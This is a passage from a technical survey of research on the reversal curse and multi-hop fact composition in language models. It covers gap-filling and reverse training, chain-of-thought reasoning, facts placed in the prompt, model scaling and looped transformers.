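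Blank infilling leaves the text in its original order and changes what the model must predict. When "Daphne Barrington" is hidden at the start of a sentence, the model must predict her name from the description that follows. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect using GLM models, which support both next-token training and infilling. On the same invented people, GLM-2B scored 0% in reverse after next-token training and 88% after infilling. They then adapted Llama to a similar objective and called the method BICO. It failed on facts taught description first, where the right description became more likely but the model still seldom wrote it.

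The amount of text hidden during training can affect whether a model learns both directions. BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, learns by predicting a fixed share of tokens that are hidden from it. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a model this way on an artificial task, it scored only about 20% in either direction. They argue that a fixed rate seldom hides the whole of a long name, so the model learns to complete the name from its visible part. When they varied the hidden share from none of the tokens to all of them, the model scored 100% in both directions. On Wikipedia text, reverse accuracy rose only modestly, from 4.3% to 7.9%, and forward accuracy fell from 14% to 11%.

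Masked diffusion models are also trained to fill gaps, and they generate text the same way, so they need not write from left to right. Jeon and colleagues argue that this training can't fully explain their success on reversed questions. Filling the gap in "___ is B" teaches a model to recover A from a clue on its right, but the reversed question, "B is ___", puts the clue on the left.

Their explanation for a one-layer model separates what it stores from how it finds it. When the gap is at position $i$ and B is at position $j$, B adds

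$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for A. The number $Y_{A,B}$ is the strength of B as evidence for A, and it does not depend on where either appears. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ determines how much of that evidence reaches the gap. Training on "___ is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and "B is ___" uses the same number.

One experiment tested this by changing how the model represents position. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position affected the stored evidence and 43.1% with the scheme most current models use, in which position affects only attention. It was 99.8% with a simpler scheme that only adjusts attention for distance.

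Larger diffusion models do less well. When He and colleagues taught LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, facts of the form "A's parent is B", it answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time but "Who is B's child?" only 47% of the time. It scored just 24% on "Whose child is A?", which runs in the trained direction but is worded differently, so much of the shortfall may come from unfamiliar phrasing. Their remedy hides whole names at once and adds some reversed facts. When the question training used only the original wording, this remedy raised the score on "Who is B's child?" to only 50%.

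*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a diffusion model can express the reversed prediction but may still be unable to reach a newly edited fact from the reversed question.

### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once, in a form it can use either way, or store it separately for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to find out which. They trained BERT to fill gaps, and they trained Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model, on pairs of sentences in which the fact appeared first with a gap and then in full. When the gap hid the name, Gemma had to write the name after seeing the description.

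BERT then scored 86.4% in reverse on Berglund's invented celebrities, and Gemma scored 45.0%. Repeating the training without ever hiding the name, while still hiding the description and the words linking it to the name, reduced reverse accuracy to 0% for both models. The same happened on two other datasets. Seeing text on both sides was therefore not enough to produce reversal, and the models had to be trained to predict the name.

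Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the hidden states from which a trained model produces its two answers. The state for the forward question was far from the state for the reversed question. A linear classifier could not tell the change in state between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts in Gemma, or between two facts about the same person in BERT. This suggests that the models had stored the reversed fact as a separate entry and had no general operation for reversing facts. The researchers acknowledge that a linear classifier could miss a more complicated operation.

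Their conclusion is consistent with Jeon's model, in which two questions share the number $Y_{A,B}$, because both questions ask for A given B. A question that asks for B given A uses a different number, $Y_{B,A}$. Masked training fills in both numbers because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, so even a diffusion model that answers in both directions may have a separate entry for each direction.

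### Whether reversed data solves the problem or sidesteps it

Golovneva and colleagues propose reverse training to help resolve the reversal curse. Many facts appear only once in a training set, and so in only one order. Reversing the text provides the other order without anyone having to identify the facts. The model must also transfer what it learns from the reversed text to ordinary questions, which takes more than repeating a memorised sentence.

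Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that reversed data and gap-filling objectives work around the problem without solving it, because the model still does not store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. Lv and colleagues say that reversed data encourages memorisation instead of better reasoning.

Golovneva's results give the objection some support. One model read a trillion tokens backwards in pretraining, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn reversal as a general skill. After reverse fine-tuning on the invented people, it scored 78.3% on name-first facts, lower than the 85.0% for a model with ordinary pretraining and the same fine-tuning. The benefit seems to come from reversing the particular facts.

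Reverse training works well for getting a model to answer questions about a known set of documents. But it does not bring the model much closer to deductive closure, since a model that had it would infer the reversed fact from the original without further training.

Wang and Sun's experiments show that a standard transformer can learn to reverse facts it has seen in only one direction. They trained models on facts about thousands of entities in both directions, and on facts about other entities in only one. Each entity had its own vector instead of a name made of tokens, and the training used no special objective. On unseen reversed questions, the models ranked the right answer near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that it always came first.

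When the researchers gave the entities two-token names, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They suggest two reasons. First, the model builds its representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name but in its upper layers when it is about to write the name, and it may not connect the two. Second, the model stores information about people with similar names in shared weights, so learning about one can disturb what it has stored about another.

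To address the first problem, they trained a model to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. The model's mean reciprocal rank on reversed questions was 0.86 with the shallowest design but 0.23 with the deepest. To address the second problem, they added a memory layer that gives each name nearly separate storage, which improved the results considerably. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer that still predicted names.

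These results limit what one can conclude from Coda-Forno's experiment. Wang and Sun's models could reverse a fact without having been trained to predict that fact in reverse. Such training is therefore not always necessary, although masked training on ordinary names appears to need it.

The ability also helps a model combine facts. A model that learns that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z must attach the result, 8, to Z before it can use Z elsewhere. Wang and Sun's design did this on puzzles with up to about 6,500 facts, and it outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. However, they tested only 20 puzzles of each size, and both of those models are now old.

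Wang and Sun do not claim to have a general fix. Their design requires the researcher to know in advance where each entity appears in the text, and the memory layer treats every name as a different entity. Tom Cruise's mother goes by more than one name, so the layer would treat her as more than one entity.

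## What changes when facts are in the prompt or the model can reason in writing

Most of the experiments so far required models to answer immediately from memory, which is the hardest setting for them. Reversal becomes easy when the fact is in the prompt, even for models that always fail at it from memory. Most two-hop questions become easy when the model can write a chain of thought, but writing one helps much less with reversal.

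| | Immediate answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | Two-hop: many errors, and chance level when both facts are invented. Reversal: close to 0% in controlled tests. | Two-hop: mostly right. Reversal: better, but only when the model can think of the answer as a candidate. |
| In-context facts | Two-hop: anywhere from chance to perfect, depending on the model. Reversal: close to 100%. | Both should be easy, since the model can copy each step from the prompt. |

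### Reversal in context

Berglund and colleagues put their invented facts into GPT-3's prompt, one at a time, and asked for each in the other order. All four sizes of GPT-3 reversed every fact, except that the smallest, with 350 million parameters, missed one in 30 of the description-first facts.

This test was easy because, apart from three worked examples, the prompt contained only the fact in question, so a model could score 100% by copying the name from the last statement. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole set of documents about Berglund's celebrities, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then checked whether, given a description, the model assigned the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones.

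Gemini was almost always right with the documents in its prompt but almost never right after fine-tuning on them, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description.

Attention can explain the difference. When the prompt contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model asked about the film can look back to its title and copy the name beside it, so the order of the two hardly matters. Without the sentence in the prompt, the model has to retrieve the fact from its weights, and training on that sentence teaches it to retrieve the film from Barrington's name but not the reverse.

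Models do not make every simple inference from facts in the prompt, however. Lampinen's team also used nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Having the facts in context still beat fine-tuning, but by less. In another dataset, they disguised 110 real categories of animals and objects with made-up words. Having the facts in context helped with reversals and with syllogisms that combine two premises. But it barely helped when the only fact the documents gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest.

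### Two-hop questions in context

Two-hop questions can be hard even when both facts are in the prompt. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them on a trillion tokens. The test prompt, about 100 tokens long, listed three people's birth years, followed by statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random would give 33.3% accuracy.

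Almost every model scored within five points of that, except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The models failed at following the link from one person to another, but they were right at least 99% of the time when the prompt listed five people's birth years and asked for one of them.

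Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 does far better on a similar task. The prompt contained a table for each hop, such as a list of years with the winner of each year's Nobel Prize in Physics, so the model only had to match entries, not recall facts. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, all without a chain of thought.

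The two results are compatible. Opus 4.5 is a leading commercial model with extensive training after pretraining, whereas Allen-Zhu deliberately tested models without it. The repetition probably matters too. A model processes text from left to right, so when a table comes before the question, the model processes the table before the text that identifies the relevant row. On a second reading, the question has already appeared, so the model can pick out that row.

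Allen-Zhu's other experiments suggest that the small models need more multi-hop examples than ordinary web text contains. Transformers with under 100 million parameters and extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly became almost perfect at an artificial multi-hop task when their training data included examples of it. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining, because a skill the model lacks at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later.

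Irrelevant facts also make the task harder. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) tested Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, on prompts that state a species' genus and that genus's family, then ask for the species' family. Adding one unrelated linked pair of facts in the same form halved the probability the model gave to the right family.

Reversal is harder than two-hop reasoning when models work from memory, but easier when the facts are in the prompt. From memory, Llama 3 8B could sometimes join an invented fact to a real one, while no model in the controlled tests could immediately reverse a fact. With the facts in the prompt, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters reverses almost everything, while models more than 20 times larger can be near chance on two-hop questions. Reversal then requires one search through the prompt, whereas a two-hop question requires two,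 and the second can't start until the first has finished.

### Writing down the bridge

A chain of thought turns a two-hop question into two single-fact questions, as in the question about Tesla's age and the atomic number. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, it only needs to recall where Hay was born, a fact it learned in training.

The models that Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained on these invented couples could answer this way but not immediately, so the researchers tried to improve Llama 3 8B's immediate answers by changing how it learned the facts. In one experiment, they trained the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, so that the model could retrieve them in the right order. In another, they trained a middle layer to represent the spouse. In both cases, immediate answers stayed close to chance.

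They suggest that the representation of Hay a model forms to produce her name may not work as the start of the next look-up. Writing the name avoids this mismatch because the model then reads it as input. The written name also passes through the lower layers again, where Zhang and colleagues found that small models look up single facts.

If a model recalls the two facts with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the errors are independent, it should answer a proportion of about

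$$p_1 \times p_2$$

of two-hop questions correctly with a chain of thought. Opus 4.5 comes close to this on real facts. It answered 99.7% of single-fact questions correctly. On questions that chained two to four such facts, one would therefore expect about 99%, and it scored 96.8% when it could reason in writing.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a larger remaining gap. They compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary models from the same companies and generation. They tested each model on 100 examples from each of four tasks. The compositionality gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for the company's reasoning model, o4-mini.

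These numbers probably understate what a chain of thought can do. The models differ in more than their reasoning, and Khandelwal and Pavlick warn that they can't identify the cause of o4-mini's improvement because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the model works. The reasoning models had a budget of 2,000 tokens, so some may have run out. Most importantly, the prompts left the relations unstated, whereas the questions for Opus 4.5 stated every relation. A model that gave a book's year of publication instead of its author's year of birth would therefore widen the measured gap even if it could join the two facts.

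### Why reversal is harder to reason out

The 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models* tested the same models for both kinds of failure. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Forger, born on October 2, 1996, and then asked whether Anya was born in an even month. The models could state everyone's birth month perfectly, but they could not answer this question immediately, even after fine-tuning on 25,000 examples. They succeeded when they learned to write the month before answering, but this practice did not improve their immediate answers.

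The models scored virtually 0% when asked who was born on October 2, 1996, and no prompt, training method or model size changed this. Only adding the reversed fact to the training data worked.

The model fails the question about the month because it can retrieve the fact but can't process it further before it has to answer. Written reasoning gives it time to do that. On reversal questions, the model can't retrieve the fact from the information in the question, so it can't write the fact down either.

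A theorem in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* illustrates, for a simplified transformer, why written reasoning helps with composition but not reversal. Training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" strengthens the weights for both steps, but not necessarily a direct weight from A to C. The model can still get from A to C by writing B first, because it has learned both steps. Getting from B back to A requires a weight that training didn't strengthen, and no intermediate step would help.

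Suppose a model has learned a fact only in the form "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and is asked "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" It can retrieve the fact if it starts from Tom Cruise, so a useful chain of thought would begin with his name, but his name is the answer.

A model asked to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can still guess. People rarely ask about an unknown woman's son unless he is famous, so he probably is, and the model could list famous men and recall the mother of each. It might write that Brad Pitt's mother is Jane Pitt and move on, then write that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and stop. Each check uses a fact in the direction the model learned it. The model is doing in writing the search that Bayes' rule describes.

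This could work well for celebrities. In Berglund's celebrity test, GPT-4 could name the parent in all 1,573 parent–child pairs when given the child, but it named the right child only 33% of the time when given the parent. If it had gone through all 1,000 celebrities and recalled each one's parents, it would have come across every pair. At about 20 tokens per celebrity, the full list would take about 20,000 tokens, which is a lot for one trivia question but within what current reasoning models can write.

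The success rate for this method is about

$$g \times p,$$

where $g$ is the probability that the model writes down the right candidate and $p$ is the probability that it then recalls the fact about that candidate. For a two-hop question, both factors are probabilities of recalling a fact from a name the model has already seen. Here, $g$ depends on how many candidates there are and how readily the model thinks of the right one. It is high for Tom Cruise, but it would be tiny for Anya Forger, one of 100,000 people whom Allen-Zhu and Li's models could never have listed within their limit of 512 tokens.

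This may be why written reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash above chance on reversal in Chaudhry's experiment without making the task easy. The extra training in producing names from the list would have helped the model generate candidates.

A model can reverse a fact much more easily while the text is still in its prompt. Lampinen's team used this to improve fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that connected different documents, and added the output to the training data. A model fine-tuned on the combined data named Berglund's celebrities from their descriptions about as well as a model with the documents in its prompt. In effect, the model worked out some of the consequences of its new facts before storing them. Without this step, it would later have to search for the reversed fact among everything it might generate.

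### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Reasoning helps with reversed questions about facts in ordinary text. When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 reason, its recall of facts it had stored rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Across the models designed for reasoning, written thought recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model had failed to give immediately, but only 5% to 20% of the facts it had not stored, so the models were mostly retrieving answers and not working them out from other facts. Reasoning also made the models give the correct answer more consistently, so the gains did not come from more varied guesses, one of which might be right.

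Many of these facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training data, so GPT-5 may have stored a reversed version that it had trouble retrieving. Retrieving that version would be easier than reversing a fact it had learned in only one direction. If models store the two directions as separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded, reasoning can help a model retrieve the reversed entry only if it exists. Otherwise, the model has to guess candidates.

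Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need only one fact. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, which avoids comparing two different models. The chains of thought mostly consisted of possible answers, related facts or descriptions of how one might search for the answer, and rarely contained logical steps.

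To test whether the content mattered, one experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so part of the benefit came from the extra computation of processing more tokens. But on the harder set, the benefit declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

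Meaningless text also helps with two-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on stored facts rose from 46% to 60% when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300. Some facts that look irretrievable only need more processing, so there is no sharp line between processing and retrieval failures.

To find out why real reasoning worked better than filler, Gekhman's team extracted the related facts from each chain of thought and removed any statement that gave away the answer. With this list in the prompt and reasoning switched off, the model regained most of the benefit. Related facts seem to make the right answer easier to retrieve, which could help with reversal as well. A model that can't say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club might write that the club was in Manchester. That would make Manchester bands easier to retrieve, and Oasis is an obvious one to check.

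One of their results seems to conflict with the two-hop experiments, because reasoning helped no more with multi-step questions than with simple ones. But only about a tenth of the questions in that dataset were multi-step, so the estimate is imprecise. The questions were also about obscure facts, so even a model that could join facts perfectly would often fail because it couldn't recall one of them.

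Models may not use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that telling them to "think step-by-step" improved their answers to factual questions, even though they already reasoned by default. The gains were small, at 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on two sets of questions. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics, probably because training had already taught the models to reason well about it.

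Written reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman's team used a model with web search to check the facts in every chain of thought, and found that chains containing a false claim were much more likely to end in a wrong answer. In a two-hop question, a wrong bridge usually makes the final answer wrong. In a search through candidates, a model that wrongly writes that some other actor's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer will stop before reaching Tom Cruise. Gekhman's team raised accuracy by favouring chains of thought whose facts had all passed the check, but this requires a source of facts outside the model.

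## Whether the failures persist as models grow

A chain of thought lets a model join most of the facts it has stored, though it helps much less with reversal. A large enough model might not need one. The claim that the failures "persist with scale" can mean that the failure rate stays the same as models grow, or that it falls without ever reaching zero. A fall from 70% to 40% rules out the first but is only weak evidence against the second.

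"Growth" is also ambiguous. A model's size is its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. A new generation may differ in size, training text, training methods and architecture all at once, and companies usually publish little about any of these. A comparison between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro can therefore show progress but not its cause. Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models from a single family, which the developer has trained in much the same way.

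### The compositionality gap and model size

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models of different sizes within two families, using 100 examples from each of four tasks. The tasks were translating a word's antonym into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is located, and giving the birth year of a book's author. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the compositionality gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion.

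The gap is not constant in either family, but both curves flattened as the models grew, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the instruction-tuned version of the 405-billion one. Over the nearly nine doublings from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Llama gap shrank by about four points per doubling on average. Even at that rate, a Llama model would need about 1,000 times more parameters to close the remaining gap.

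The flat stretch at the end is less certain than the overall decline. Instruction tuning may have changed how well the largest model handled the bare lists of examples in the prompts. With 400 examples, a difference of a few points would also be hard to detect. The overall decline may have more than one cause, since larger models are probably better at working out the unstated relations from the examples.

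The evidence for a constant gap comes from facts that a model has never practised combining. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on invented biographies and tested them on the people in those biographies who appeared in no two-hop text.

| Parameters | Single-fact accuracy | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
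| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

These models are tiny by current standards, and a sixfold range of sizes is weak evidence about models with 400 billion parameters. The researchers give a more general argument that size would not help. They say the models fail on the held-out people because the training data never uses those people's facts in combination, and that no number of parameters can supply a missing training signal.

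The argument seems right for ordinary transformers, and it is consistent with the decline in Llama 3. Real training text probably gives a model some practice with many facts. An ordinary transformer needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers, and a larger model has more room for such copies, so it may learn more from the same practice. If so, size helps a model use the practice in its training data but cannot make up for practice the data lacks.

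Training on pairs of facts also doesn't prepare a model for longer chains. The two-hop text raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 76% for the people it covered, but left their three-hop accuracy at 1%. The researchers cite work by Yao and colleagues, who found that models can learn longer chains from training examples, but the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the number of hops. If so, developers cannot easily close the gap on long chains by collecting more text.

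Model size also matters when the facts are given in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, only the largest transformers did clearly better than guessing on the birth-year questions. Neither combining attention with other ways of carrying information along the text nor rewording the questions made two-hop reasoning reliable.

### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

Progress between generations has been much faster. The best evidence on stored facts comes from the question set that includes the one about Tesla's age at death and the atomic number. When answering immediately, GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

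These scores set an upper limit on the compositionality gap. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop gap was 40% if it could recall every fact in the test, and smaller if it failed to recall some. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's gap was at most about 90%, and may have been well below that if it failed to recall many of the facts.

Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5, so a newer model is not always better. The gap between models also depends on which facts are tested. On a subset meant to contain better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

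Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with the count from 1 to 300. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% on two-hop questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% on three-hop questions instead of 34%. A plain prompt can therefore make a model look worse at combining facts than it is.

Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. The tester worked around this by writing the start of Gemini's reply and marking any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Writing the start of the reply is unusual and may have lowered Gemini's scores. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned in a part of the response that the service did not return, which would have raised them.

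In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. As a test for 2026, he proposed adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0%.

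When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5's score dropped to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%. Both models can surely name most elements from their atomic numbers. In a sum, the model can look up the two facts side by side, because neither depends on the other. To name the element, it has to start another look-up from a number that appears nowhere in the text. The experiments on small transformers also identified this as the difficult step.

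Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the wider trend with 14 models and 43 benchmarks. For each model, they estimated how long a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. This time doubled about once a year from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, when it reached about three minutes. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and other subjects, so they don't measure the compositionality gap itself, but the trend suggests that immediate answers improved steadily across generations. When models can write out their reasoning, the equivalent time has grown about twice as fast.

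### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 multi-hop prompts. The prompts used real facts, but Subramani made up the questions, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model, and according to OpenAI's system, neither model reasoned before answering. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

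Four of the prompts form a sequence in which each one after the first replaces a name in the previous prompt with a description. They all ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city named its airport after this inventor, and the prompts identify the city in different ways. The step counts below include going from the city to the inventor as one step.

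| How the prompt identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Sol seldom solved even the shortest version. Astra always solved it and answered the four-step and five-step versions correctly more often than not, but it mostly failed when the prompt replaced Ulm with a description that any strong model could resolve. Even its 20% success rate there may overstate its ability. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so guessing among the six corresponding elements would be right about one time in six.

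The drop from 62% to 20% is close to a compositionality gap, because the only change was a well-known fact. Assuming Astra can name Einstein's birthplace, it failed at least two-thirds of the time on a question whose parts it could usually handle. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three.

This test was informal. Twenty answers to one question are good evidence about that question but weak evidence about similar ones, and the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be due to chance. Astra may also have skipped some steps. For example, Ulm and the Danube are often mentioned together, so a model could go from one to the other without a separate look-up. Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions, and Sol's scores support that view, since a strong association should have helped Sol too.

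Astra does much better when the facts are in the prompt. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's score on a task from the suite Ward and colleagues used, in which the model follows a chain of look-ups through the text it is given. GPT-5.5 got 63% of these questions right. Astra got all of them right, including chains of ten hops, whereas it was failing at six hops on stored facts.

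In the same evaluation, Astra's time horizon for immediate answers was probably 15 to 40 minutes, up from three minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks. To get a usable curve, the evaluators added ten imaginary benchmarks with very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without them, the estimate was 2.5 hours. Both estimates are well above the earlier trend, which projected about seven minutes by 2028.

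### Running the same layers again

OpenAI has not explained in detail why Astra is so much better at this than Sol. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sebastian Raschka points out in an article on the design that Pachocki's statement could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4, but he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping.

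Raschka uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, as an example of looping. It has 22 layers. When a hidden state leaves layer 22, the model sends it back to layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again before predicting a token. The computation is as long as in a 44-layer model, but the model stores the weights of only 22 layers.

Looping could help a model that identifies John Lennon only at layer 12 but has to look up his spouse in layer 8. With 22 looped layers, layer 8 runs again as step 30, when the hidden state already contains Lennon.

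Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested whether transformers can combine facts about made-up symbols. The training data included 40,000 facts, 5% of which appeared in no two-hop training question. Each test question joined two of these isolated facts. A four-layer transformer that ran its layers once never learned to answer them, but the same design learned to when it ran its layers two or more times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, got none right however long it trained.

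The looped model succeeds here where the eight-layer model fails, although it has only about half as many weights in its layers. This comparison separates the effect of architecture from that of parameter count more clearly than any other in this literature. The looped model first memorised the training data, then learned to join practised facts in new ways, and only much later learned to join isolated ones. Looped models could also answer questions with more hops than those in the training data if they ran extra passes, but too many passes made their answers worse.

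Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they made the top four layers of their eight-layer model share weights with the bottom four. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and to 84% when both were. A Llama-style version reached 83% and 54% in the same two tests. On real facts written as ordinary sentences, the two designs scored 74% to 79% with one isolated fact and 62% to 66% with two.

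Looping does not always work this well. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with two separate sets of 500 entities. The training data included single facts about both sets, but two-hop questions about only one. A looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the practised set and only 8.3% about the other. In Kohli's experiment, the isolated facts were scattered among practised ones, so the model may have practised with many of the same entities, whereas in Fu's the model had never used any entity in the second set as a bridge.

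The failures came from how the model represented the bridge entity. After the first pass, Fu and colleagues could read the correct bridge entity from the hidden state with almost complete certainty, even for the unpractised set. But the hidden state differed from the vector that the model uses when it reads that entity's name. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The second pass therefore received an input unlike any name it had learned to look up.

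The researchers then mixed the hidden state in roughly equal parts with the vector for the name, which they took from the model's own best guess. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on both sets, without retraining the model or giving it the answer. Their own architecture, DiscoLoop, does this mixing between passes and reached near-perfect accuracy. Running the layers twice solves the problem of where the second fact is, but the model still has to represent the bridge in a form that the look-up can use.

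Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping (reusing layers) improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged. Looping should therefore narrow the compositionality gap, because a model would answer more joined questions correctly while knowing both facts for about the same number of questions.

Subramani suspects looping explains Astra's results, because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. According to Subramani, OpenAI says Astra is simply more intelligent and recurrence is not the reason. Raschka thinks better training methods and data probably matter more than looping. The small-model experiments make looping a plausible cause but can't confirm it, because Sol and Astra probably differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published a comparison that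 changes only the architecture.

### The reversal curse and model size

The reversal curse shows no comparable decline. For each size of GPT-3, the table averages the three runs in which Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random one. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely name. If a model had learned to reverse the facts, the difference in the last column would be positive.

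| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Right name | Random name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.6 | −10.0 | −0.6 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.4 | −9.6 | −0.8 |
| 175 billion | −13.6 | −13.4 | −0.2 |

The largest model has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the right name is no more likely than the random one at any size. The differences are not statistically significant and follow no trend. The experiment with instructions gave the same result for Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

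There is less evidence on later models. The 2026 tests in which models learned facts in one order covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and models with up to 8 billion parameters, all of which still had difficulty with reversal. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so the claim that size makes no difference is based mainly on results from GPT-3.

Larger models store more facts from ordinary text, but they are not clearly better at reversing them. Among the Gemma 3 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the share of Wikipedia facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share of facts that a model had stored but could not reliably produce grew, to as much as 40% without written reasoning. A fact counted as known only if the model could answer questions about it in both directions, with two wordings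 for each.

The strongest models in that study had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but still could not recall all of them on demand, and recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited ones. Without written reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited ones.

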